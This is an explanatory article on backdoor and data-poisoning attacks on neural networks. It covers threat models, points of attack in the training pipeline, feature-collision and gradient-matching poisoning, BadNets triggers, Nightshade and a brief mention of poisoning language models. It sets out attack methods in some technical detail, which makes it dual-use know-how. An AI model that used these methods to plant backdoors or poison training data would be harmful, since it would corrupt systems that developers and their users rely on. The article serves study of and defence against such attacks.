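# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on neural networks, and why many robustness toolkits leave them out

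## How neural networks are trained and where an attacker can interfere

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its designers specify a general calculation with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure called training tunes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone who can tamper with the examples or the tuning can change what the network does. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data to make the resulting model misbehave. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. Poisoning the data is one way to plant a backdoor. Both attacks are training-time attacks, whereas an evasion attack alters only an input to the model.

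Developers often test how well a model withstands an adversary by using a robustness toolkit, a software library that runs published attacks against the model and counts how often it still gives the right answer. Many widely used toolkits contain only evasion attacks, so a model can withstand every attack in one of them and still contain a backdoor.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested the same networks against evasion and backdoor attacks. They put a small patch of pixels on 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained one network normally and another with adversarial training, a defence that feeds the network attacked images while it learns. Under a standard evasion attack, the ordinary network classified 0% of test images correctly and the defended one 48.9%.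 But the backdoor worked on 64.1% of patched images in the ordinary network and 99.9% in the defended one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with a mathematically guaranteed defence against small input changes was 94.6% accurate under evasion, but the backdoor worked on 92.4% of patched digits.

It is less clear whether hardening a model against evasion generally makes backdoors worse. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the kind of adversarial training matters, and that training on spatially distorted images gives notable protection against the common patch backdoors. Even without a general trade-off, a network can have a very good evasion score and a working backdoor, as the MNIST network did.

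### What training does

Take a classifier for traffic signs, the example that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used in the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. Its input is a photograph, which the computer holds as a long list of pixel values. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each kind of sign, and the highest probability decides the answer. In between lie layers of calculation. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a table of weights, adds a further set of numbers (the biases), and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function φ:

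aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

A person normally chooses the network's architecture, which consists of the number and type of layers and the connections between them. Training determines the weights and biases, written together as Θ.

Training needs photographs with labels, that is, with the correct answers attached. A loss function L turns each prediction into a number that is small when the prediction agrees with the label. With cross-entropy, a common choice, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A stop sign that gets a probability of 0.9 for "stop" costs about 0.1; one that gets a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The aim is to find the weights with the smallest total loss over all the training images:

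Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here F_Θ is the network with weights Θ, xᵢ is a photograph and zᵢ is its label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. Instead, the training code takes a small batch of photographs and computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. A doctored photograph enters the sum in the same way as an unaltered one, so it influences the same weights.

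A network can memorise its training photographs, so developers measure its accuracy on a test set of photographs that they kept out of training. This gives the model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on inputs without a trigger, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues built a sign classifier that responded to triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped by less than 1%. A test set would expose the backdoor only if it happened to contain signs with the right sticker, and the developer does not know which sticker to photograph.

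Training a network from scratch is expensive, so many developers take one that somebody else has trained and continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. For example, a developer with a small set of Swedish sign photographs can take a classifier for US signs, keep the layers that detect edges and shapes, and retrain only the last few layers.

### Points of entry along the training pipeline

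The training pipeline is everything that produces a model: data collection, labelling, pretrained weights, training code and fine-tuning. For the sign classifier, it starts with collecting and labelling photographs, which takes time and money that many organisations do not have. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), this pushes developers towards outside sources that they cannot trust. An attacker can post doctored sign photographs where an automatic collector will find them, without needing access to the developer's machines. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that the developer can follow an honest procedure from then on and still end up with an infected model.

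An attacker can also interfere with the labels. A dishonest annotator can label stop signs as speed limit signs without changing the images. If trusted staff assign the labels, the attacker must use images whose labels look correct, which is called clean-label poisoning. Attacks are possible even when the images and labels are both sound. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that planted backdoors purely by changing the order in which the training code drew its data.

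If a developer starts from downloaded weights, an attacker can plant a backdoor in them without touching the developer's data. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor into a classifier for US traffic signs, then retrained it on clean data for Swedish signs. The new classifier's accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a backdoor. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained a classifier for German signs on Belgian ones, a backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, while one written directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass through the new data.

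The training code is a less obvious target. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss and never sees the photographs, the training run or the finished model. During training, the altered code creates examples containing the trigger and adds their loss to the ordinary loss, so the network learns the backdoor along with its ordinary task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three of the most popular open-source training libraries of the time and found that tests of the loss code checked the shape of its output but not the value. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* ranks code poisoning as the attack that requires the least access and could reach the most victims.

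Careful developers might discard any weights they did not produce and train again from scratch. This removes backdoors created by poisoned data or hand-edited weights, because those backdoors are stored in the weights, but it fails if the architecture itself is malicious. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a network with an extra connection from the input image to a later layer, where ordinary components respond to a small checkerboard pattern. They then wiped all the weights, as a defender might, and retrained on a completely different task using photographs of faces. The backdoors from poisoned data and edited weights were gone, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to random guessing whenever the pattern appeared. The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives, and anyone who reads the model's definition closely can see the extra connection. However, developers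 routinely copy model definitions from open-source projects, and few read them that closely.

A developer without enough computing power may outsource all of the training to a cloud provider. The provider, or an insider there, can change the data, the training settings or the final weights, and the developer sees only the trained model that comes back. Collaborative training, in which many participants each train on private data and send updates to a central server, has a similar weakness because the server cannot inspect the data behind an update.

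An attacker can also interfere outside training. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps the path from raw data to a running model and marks 24 points, lettered A to X, where an attacker could insert a backdoor. They include data cleaning, the split between training and test data, the starting weights, the compression of the finished weights, the hardware and the operating system. Several involve the compiler, the program that translates a model into a form that a phone or a car can run. An evasion attack works only at point X, the input to the model.

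The map shows where attacks are possible, but sources differ on whether attackers use these openings in practice. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, state that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) credits the security company Protect AI with the first confirmed real-world examples of backdoors inserted at the compiler stage.

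### Threat models

Because an attacker can interfere at so many points, calling a model "secure" means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, define a threat model as a profile of attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities. Cinà and colleagues add knowledge as a separate element, which gives the usual three elements of goal, knowledge and capability.

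An attacker seeking an integrity violation might want a sign classifier to read stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limits but otherwise work normally. For an availability violation, the attacker would try to make the classifier fail so often that its owner switches it off. An attacker could also try to extract private information, though Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack with that aim. The attacker's goal also includes whether particular inputs must fail or any input will do, and whether the model must give a specific wrong answer or any error is enough.

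An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and can at most query the model. White-box attackers are often unrealistic, but researchers study them because a defence that works against the worst case should also work against weaker attackers. An attacker with partial knowledge can collect similar data, train a substitute model and use it to prepare the attack.

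*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists six kinds of attacker capability: control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at use, plus query access and "label limit". The last is a restriction, which applies to attackers who cannot choose the labels of their poisoned examples. Researchers who study poisoning usually also quantify capability by the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, such as Weng and colleagues' 5%.

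These elements constrain one another. Suppose a malicious cloud provider wants to ruin the sign classifier. The provider has full control over training, but the customer will check the returned model on a validation set and reject it if the accuracy is poor. Cinà and colleagues conclude that crude sabotage of accuracy is not feasible when training is outsourced. The provider could instead slow the model down or plant a backdoor, which passes the accuracy check.

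### Three training settings

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by how the victim's model is trained. In training from scratch, the victim runs the training, starts from random weights, and uses data from outside sources that an attacker may have accessed. In fine-tuning, the victim also runs the training, but starts from a pretrained model, typically downloaded from an untrusted source, and fits a new final classifier with collected data. In both cases the attacker controls some fraction of the data. In outsourced training, the victim supplies the data and a third party does everything else, so the attacker controls the training procedure and the victim has only a validation set and the finished model.

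The scheme suits data poisoning, but it assumes that users who run their own training control it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code breaks that assumption, as does copying a backdoored architecture. A team that trains from scratch on photographs it took itself is safe from poisoned web data but still exposed to both of these attacks.

### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

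The distinction between attacks on training and attacks on the trained model predates the current wave of neural networks. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks with spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind. They called an attack causative if it alters the training process through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training unchanged and probes the learner, or analyses it offline, to discover what it lets through. They also separated integrity attacks from availability attacks, and targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones, which gives eight classes.

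Their 2010 paper illustrates the difference with a spammer. In an exploratory attack, the spammer disguises a message until the existing filter lets it pass. In a causative attack, the spammer first sends harmless messages that contain the words of the coming advertisement in a different order. The filter retrains on these messages, learns to treat those words as harmless, and then lets the advertisement through. The causative attack takes more preparation because the spammer has to make sure the filter retrains before the campaign starts, but the advertisement then needs no disguise.

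NIST's taxonomy keeps the division but calls the two sides training-time and deployment-time attacks. Vassilev and colleagues broaden the training side to include control of labels, model parameters and code as well as data. Evasion falls on the exploratory, or deployment-time, side, so toolkits that test only evasion leave out training-time attacks. Backdoors fit less neatly because the attacker plants one during training and usually has to present the trigger when the model is used. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already built an exception, a model that rates every film review containing a certain name as positive. Ordinary reviewers supply the trigger without knowing it, so the attacker doesn't need to control the test inputs.

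## How poisoned training data changes a model

A data-poisoning attacker needs neither a trigger nor access to the finished model, because the victim's own training on the poisoned data corrupts the model. Even in a classifier small enough to work out by hand, a single bad training example can change the answer for an unaltered input.

Suppose a classifier sorts numbers into two classes, A and B, using a threshold midway between the means of their training examples. The A examples are 0, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1. The B examples are 8, 9 and 10, with a mean of 9. The threshold is therefore 5, and anything below it goes to A. An attacker now adds one point at 17 and labels it A. The mean of A becomes (0 + 1 + 2 + 17)/4 = 5, and the threshold moves to (5 + 9)/2 = 7. An input of 6 used to go to B and now goes to A. All six original points are still classified correctly, so a developer who checks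 the classifier against them will find nothing wrong.

The point at 17 is easy to spot because it is labeled A but lies deep among the B values. An attacker who cannot choose labels could get the same result with four points at 4.9. The original classifier already puts 4.9 in A, so the label looks correct, and together the four points move the threshold to about 6.1. This method, called clean-label poisoning, takes more points here, but a reviewer would find no wrong labels.

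### Indiscriminate and targeted attacks

Flipping the input 6 is a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses particular test inputs in advance and wants the model to get those wrong. The same classifier also allows an indiscriminate attack, in which the attacker wants more errors on ordinary inputs. If the attacker puts the extra point at 29 instead of 17, the threshold rises to 8.5 and the classifier misclassifies the input 8, one of B's own training points.

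Indiscriminate poisoning is therefore an attack on availability, and targeted poisoning is an attack on integrity. According to the NIST (2025) taxonomy, developers can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring accuracy and similar measures, but targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. One possible reason is that a test set can miss the change. In the arithmetic above, the point at 17 changes the answer only for inputs between 5 and 7, so a test set with no inputs in that range gives the same score with or without the point. Some attacks fall between the two types. Cinà and colleagues describe one that targets a subpopulation, meaning every input that shares certain features.

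Targeted poisoning suits an attacker who can't control the input when the model is used. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages, so evasion is impossible, but can send their own messages to people whose mail helps train the filter.

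### The two-level problem

An attacker who decides where to put a poisoned point is solving one optimisation problem with another inside it. Cinà and colleagues write the indiscriminate version in a form equivalent to this:

max over δ ∈ Δ of L(V, Θ\*)

subject to Θ\* ∈ arg min over Θ of ℒ(D ∪ D_p^δ, Θ)

The second line describes the victim's ordinary training. D is the clean training data, D_p is the set of examples the attacker controls, δ stands for the attacker's changes to them, and D_p^δ is the changed set. The symbol ∪ means the victim trains on D and D_p^δ together. As before, Θ stands for the model's weights and Θ\* for weights that minimise the training loss, here written ℒ.

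The first line is the attacker's goal. V is a set of clean examples that represent the inputs the model will receive later, and L is the model's loss on them. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example those that shift each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 levels. The attacker chooses changes from Δ to maximize L, knowing that the victim will then minimize ℒ.

For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises L(V, Θ\*) + L(V_t, Θ\*), where V_t contains the target inputs with the wrong labels the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on everything else, so that the attack goes unnoticed.

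In the threshold example, the inner problem has a simple solution. One extra A point at position x puts the threshold at 4.875 + x/8, so the attacker can calculate that x must be greater than 9 to flip the input 6. A deep network has no such formula, because its weights come from many thousands of gradient steps, each starting where the last one ended. To learn how a change to one pixel affects the final weights, the attacker would have to trace derivatives back through the entire training run, adjust the pixel slightly, and start again. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, call direct optimisation intractable for this reason. The attacker also usually doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the batches, so even an exact solution would hold for only one training run. Practical attacks on deep networks replace the inner problem with one that takes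 less computation.

### Gradient ascent on a support vector machine

The inner problem is much easier for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only some training points, called support vectors, determine the boundary's position. If a poisoned point moves slightly and the same points remain support vectors, known equations give the resulting shift in the boundary.

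Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used these equations to attack availability. They copied a point from one class, gave it the other class's label, and moved it step by step in the direction that most increased the loss on a validation set. They recomputed the boundary after each step and stopped when the loss no longer rose noticeably. The method uses the approximation that the set of support vectors stays the same during each small step. It finds a good position for the poison, but not necessarily the best one. They assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they admitted is generally unrealistic.

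"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs shown, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack's optimisation had straightened the lower part of a 7 until it resembled a 1. The training sets were very small, and results varied a lot between runs.

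The approach does not scale to deep networks. It requires inverting a matrix with roughly one row and one column for each support vector. The equivalent matrix for a network has one of each for every weight, and a network can have millions of weights. Later researchers found ways to approximate the gradient with less computation, but Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously damage deep networks in practical settings. The clean-label attacks that did work on deep networks required altering a large fraction of the training set. A targeted attack has a narrower goal, since it only has to change one answer.

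### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues avoided the inner problem by attacking fine-tuning. When a developer retrains only the last layer of a downloaded network, the other layers stay fixed. These fixed layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer learns a boundary between the classes in this feature space. An attacker who has the same downloaded network can therefore calculate any image's features in advance.

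To make a fish photograph t come out as "dog", the attacker starts with a dog photograph b and looks for a poisoned image p:

p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x. The first term pulls the features of the poison, p, towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog photograph, and β sets the balance. To a person, p still looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog". Training moves the boundary to put p on the dog side, and the fish photograph, which is very close to p in feature space, ends up on that side too. As an approximation, the attacker assumes that a collision in feature space will be enough and never simulates the training.

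Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a network called InceptionV3 to tell dogs from fish and repeated the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image. Every attempt succeeded, whereas an earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the setting favoured the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison.

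The attack became much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its labelled class, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this, they blended a faint copy of the target into 50 different poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the network then classified a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials, though it still started from pretrained weights.

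Feature collision is reliable when the attacker knows the victim's model, according to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), but different networks extract different features from the same image, so a collision in one may not occur in another. Later attacks surround the target instead of relying on a single collision. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates this with poisoned frog images placed around an airplane image in feature space. The model's decision boundary shifts to include the poisoned images in the frog class, and the airplane is then misclassified as a frog.

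### Gradient matching

When Geiping and colleagues tried the feature-collision objective on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it succeeded in about 1% of cases. Their own method imitates the easiest way to make a network misread an image, which is to put that image in the training set with the wrong label. A clean-label attacker can't do this directly. But because training examples influence the weights only through their gradients, poisoned images should have much the same effect if they produce a gradient in the same direction as the mislabelled target would.

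Write g_t for the gradient of the loss on the target image with the attacker's chosen label, and g_p for the summed gradient of the poisoned images with their correct-looking labels. The attacker makes small changes to the poisoned images to minimise

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. As long as the victim's training gradient stays aligned with g_t and the steps are small enough, each step that lowers the victim's training loss also lowers the attacker's loss.

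The method is approximate because the attacker aligns the gradients at only one setting of the weights, taken from a network already trained on clean data. The victim's network passes through thousands of other settings, where the alignment is not guaranteed to hold. Geiping and colleagues measured it on a ResNet-18 and found that the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. When the network was trained on clean data instead, the average turned negative after the first phase.

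The shortcut makes the attack much faster. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates a few training steps ahead on many networks, would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Their gradient matching attack took less than four hours. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images altered, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases and MetaPoison in 42.5%. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered.

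These rates depend heavily on the attack and training setup. Many developers randomly shift and flip images during training, a practice called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had not prepared for it, but only to about 91% when the attacker had. On a benchmark that allowed smaller pixel changes, gradient matching succeeded 45% to 55% of the time against a ResNet-18, but the same poisons succeeded less than 10% of the time against VGG11, an older design. Differences like these make success rates from separate papers hard to compare.

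Researchers have since extended poisoning to language models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

### Label errors and biased data

A typist who enters 17 under A by mistake moves the threshold to 7, just as the attacker did. But NIST defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during training, and describes both availability and integrity violations as "deliberate interference". Accidental label errors are therefore not poisoning under NIST's definition, however much damage they do.

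The distinction matters in practice because deliberately chosen errors are usually more harmful than random ones. Biggio and colleagues began each run with an ordinary image carrying the wrong label, as a careless annotator might produce, and the error rate rose far higher once they had optimised that image. A model that tolerates random label noise may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoning. However, a tool that screens training data can examine only the data, so it may catch a harmful example but cannot tell whether somebody made it harmful on purpose.

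Biased data, similarly, counts as poisoning only if someone skewed it on purpose. If a developer happens to collect sign photographs only in daylight, the classifier may fail at night, but nobody has attacked it. Supplying skewed examples to make a model unfair to one group is poisoning, and Cinà and colleagues cite research on such attacks. They also count Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, as evidence that poisoning happens in practice. That classification depends on whether the users meant to corrupt Tay, since a chatbot that picked up insults from ordinary conversation would only have had bad data.

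### Artists who poison their own images

Some artists deliberately alter their pictures to interfere with AI training. In *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*, Nanda (2026) reports that automated collectors took material from Cara, a social platform for artists, three times in August 2026, despite the site's tags refusing AI use. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that complying with such refusals is voluntary and that artists cannot check whether anyone does. Their tool, Nightshade, is meant to penalize those who ignore the refusals.

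Nightshade attacks models that generate images from text. For example, it slightly alters a picture of a dog so that the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat, while the picture and its caption still look right to a person. The attack uses the idea behind feature collision, but it aims to make the model draw a cat whenever a user asks for a dog, rather than to change the result for a single test input. It takes advantage of the small share of training data that covers any one concept. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, Shan and colleagues found that more than 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions.

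With 50 poisoned images for a concept, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time. Three of the four models tested were existing models updated with a batch of 100,000 new images that included the poison, and the fourth was trained from scratch on one million images. For that fourth model, the attacker needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. If that ratio held for a concept with 240,000 clean images, the attacker would need about 4,800 poisoned ones, which is far more than 50 but perhaps still possible for a large group of artists.

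Nightshade targets specific concepts, but it can also do the general damage of an indiscriminate attack. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled pictures of puppies and huskies. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one model, with 100 images each, its pictures deteriorated even for prompts they had not targeted. They used 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, so the general damage came from poisoning about a fifth of the new training data.

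Other campaigners aim for general damage from the start. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project whose organizers ask website owners to hide links to faulty computer code for AI companies to collect. Their stated aim is to damage AI systems.

Nightshade is a form of poisoning because its users deliberately alter training data to make a model misbehave. The users own the pictures, and the developer may have had no right to take them. Those facts affect whether the attack is justified, but it is still poisoning. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects to poisoning as protest because the harm may spread beyond its intended target, for example to systems used by hospitals or banks.

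Nightshade may no longer deter developers. Shan and colleagues argued that developers who detected the poison would still have to leave those pictures out, which is what the artists want. But *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and that could also remove the alterations. A developer with such a tool could clean the pictures and train on them anyway. By then, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style from imitation, more than 8.8 million times, according to *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025).

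## How a backdoor works

A model has a backdoor if it does what the attacker chose when the trigger is present, but otherwise behaves like a model that nobody has tampered with. A sign classifier that reads every sign as a speed limit could meet the first condition but not the second, and its owner would notice the fault at once.

Gu and colleagues state the conditions for a customer who pays someone else to train a network. In slightly simplified form, they are:

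A(F_Θ′, V) ≥ a\*

F_Θ′(x) = l(x) ≠ F_Θ\*(x) for every x that contains the trigger

Here Θ′ is the weights the attacker returns, and Θ\* is the weights honest training would have produced. F gives the network's predicted class. A is the network's accuracy on the customer's validation set V, a\* is the lowest accuracy the customer will accept, and l(x) is the class the attacker wants for input x.

Clean accuracy measures the first condition and the attack success rate measures the second. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define the attack success rate as

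ASR = Pr[F_Θ′(T(x)) = target, given that y ≠ target]

where T(x) is the input x with the trigger added and y is its true label. The definition leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, because a speed limit sign that the model reads as a speed limit is no success for the attacker. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, also count how often the model still gives the right answer despite the trigger. Suppose a model reads 100 stop signs with stickers as 90 speed limits, 6 stop signs and 4 warning signs. The attack success rate is 90%, and the accuracy on triggered signs is 6%.

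Some errors on triggered inputs may not come from a backdoor. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a sign classifier trained without a backdoor fell from 90.0% to 82.0% accuracy when the signs had a yellow square on them. A fair test therefore also runs the same triggered inputs through a clean model for comparison.

The trigger must also be rare in normal use, according to the documentation of TrojAI, the US programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. Otherwise the backdoor would go off during testing. Attackers can use many kinds of trigger. Wu and colleagues list small patches, faint patterns spread over the whole image, and patterns that differ from one image to the next. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that are ordinary objects, such as a red car. With these, the attacker changes some labels but not the images.

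### BadNets

Researchers had built neural-network backdoors as early as 2013, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, but research on them grew rapidly after *BadNets* appeared in 2017. In that paper, Gu and colleagues began by imagining an attacker who trains a second network to detect the trigger and overrule the original network whenever it appears. A customer who has specified the architecture would notice the extra network, so the attacker has to choose weights that make the original network do both jobs.

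BadNets first tested a backdoor on handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every clean image. The paper used a separate network for each of the 90 ways to misread one digit as another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger.

The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Gu and colleagues copied some of the stop-sign photographs, pasted a trigger the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the labels to "speed limit". They then trained a standard network on the clean photographs and the doctored copies. They did this with three triggers.

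| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The yellow square and flower triggers left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The bomb trigger lowered it by 2.9 points overall, and accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that the trigger can work outside an edited image.

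In a network with the yellow-square trigger, Gu and colleagues found that three groups of neurons in the last feature-extracting layer became active only when the trigger was present. This helps explain why the backdoor survived fine-tuning on Swedish signs, since they retrained only the later layers and so kept these neurons.

The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network built from a US model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The surviving backdoor therefore did limited damage, and it no longer forced one particular wrong answer. *BadNets* reports a drop of about 25 points, but only after Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger neurons, multiplying their input weights by 20, before handing over the US model. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor, and accuracy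 on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

In these experiments the attacker ran the training, and Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings for some of the digit networks to make the attack work. But an attacker can also succeed by changing only the data. When Turner and colleagues repeated the basic attack this way on CIFAR-10, 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for a high success rate.

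### Why clean data does not remove the trigger

A classifier with one extra weight shows why a backdoor can leave clean accuracy untouched. Suppose it gives each sign a score

s = w·x + vt

Here x is a list of ordinary features such as shape and colour, and w·x is the sum of those features, each multiplied by its weight. The number t is 1 if the sign carries a certain sticker and 0 otherwise, and v is the weight on t. A positive score means "speed limit" and a negative score means "stop".

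In the backdoored classifier, v is 8. A stop sign with w·x = −3 and no sticker has a score of −3 + 8 × 0 = −3, so the classifier labels it "stop sign". Adding the sticker raises the score to −3 + 8 × 1 = 5, which changes the label to "speed limit".

Suppose no clean photograph contains the sticker. Then t is 0 for every clean photograph, so vt is 0 whatever the value of v. A backdoored classifier with v = 8 gives each of these photographs the same score as a classifier with v = 0, which has no backdoor. The two therefore have the same accuracy on clean data, and a larger clean test set would not help tell them apart.

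Training on clean data does not correct v either. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to v is the gradient with respect to the score, multiplied by t. When t is 0, the gradient with respect to v is also 0, so training leaves v unchanged. Some training code also shrinks every weight a little at each step, which would slowly reduce v regardless of the photographs.

A few poisoned examples are enough to change this. The attacker adds stop signs with the sticker and labels them "speed limit". With a common loss for two classes, a photograph labelled "speed limit" has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−s)). If v starts at 0, a poisoned stop sign has a score of −3 and a loss of about 3.05. The gradient with respect to v is about −0.95, so training raises v. The model's answer changes to "speed limit" once v passes 3. At v = 8, the loss is below 0.01, so raising v further would barely reduce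 it. Changing v does not raise the loss on clean data. Training could also lower the loss on the poisoned signs by changing w, but that would raise the loss on clean stop signs, which limits the change.

The example also shows why the trigger has to be rare in correctly labeled photographs. If correctly labeled photographs of stop signs with stickers were as common as the poisoned ones, and w stayed fixed, the two sets of gradients would cancel at v = 3. The score for a stop sign with a sticker would then be 0, which is on the boundary.

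Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a general version of this result for a linear classifier whose inputs can vary in d directions, while clean data varies in only s of them. An attacker can use any of the unused directions as a trigger. Given enough clean and poisoned examples, a learner that fits the training data as well as possible will be accurate on clean inputs and wrong on most triggered ones. If d is sufficiently larger than s, even a randomly chosen direction is likely to work, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. The proof requires a certain number of poisoned examples, not a certain share, so the poisoning rate can be tiny when the clean dataset is very large.

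Manoj and Blum call the underlying weakness memorization capacity. It is the number of extra sets of unusual inputs that a type of classifier can label arbitrarily while still classifying all the normal data correctly. If the capacity is zero for the triggers available to the attacker, a backdoor in their sense is impossible. If it is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, as *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the theorem.

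The attack can sometimes be detected during training. Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger changes the input only slightly, and the classifier must keep a wide gap between the classes, no classifier can fit a heavily poisoned training set perfectly. If a perfect fit was expected, failing to find one shows that something is wrong. These theorems cover problems with two classes and a learner that finds the best possible fit, so they can't be used to predict how easily a particular deep network will learn a backdoor. A deep network also has no single weight v, although the neurons that Gu and colleagues found play a similar role.

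### Backdoors without false labels

The poisoned images in *BadNets* have labels that a person can see are wrong. Turner and colleagues tested how easily a developer could find such images. They hid 100 of them among 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the training set by loss. A developer could check the 300 images with the highest loss by hand in an afternoon, and about 20 of those were poisoned.

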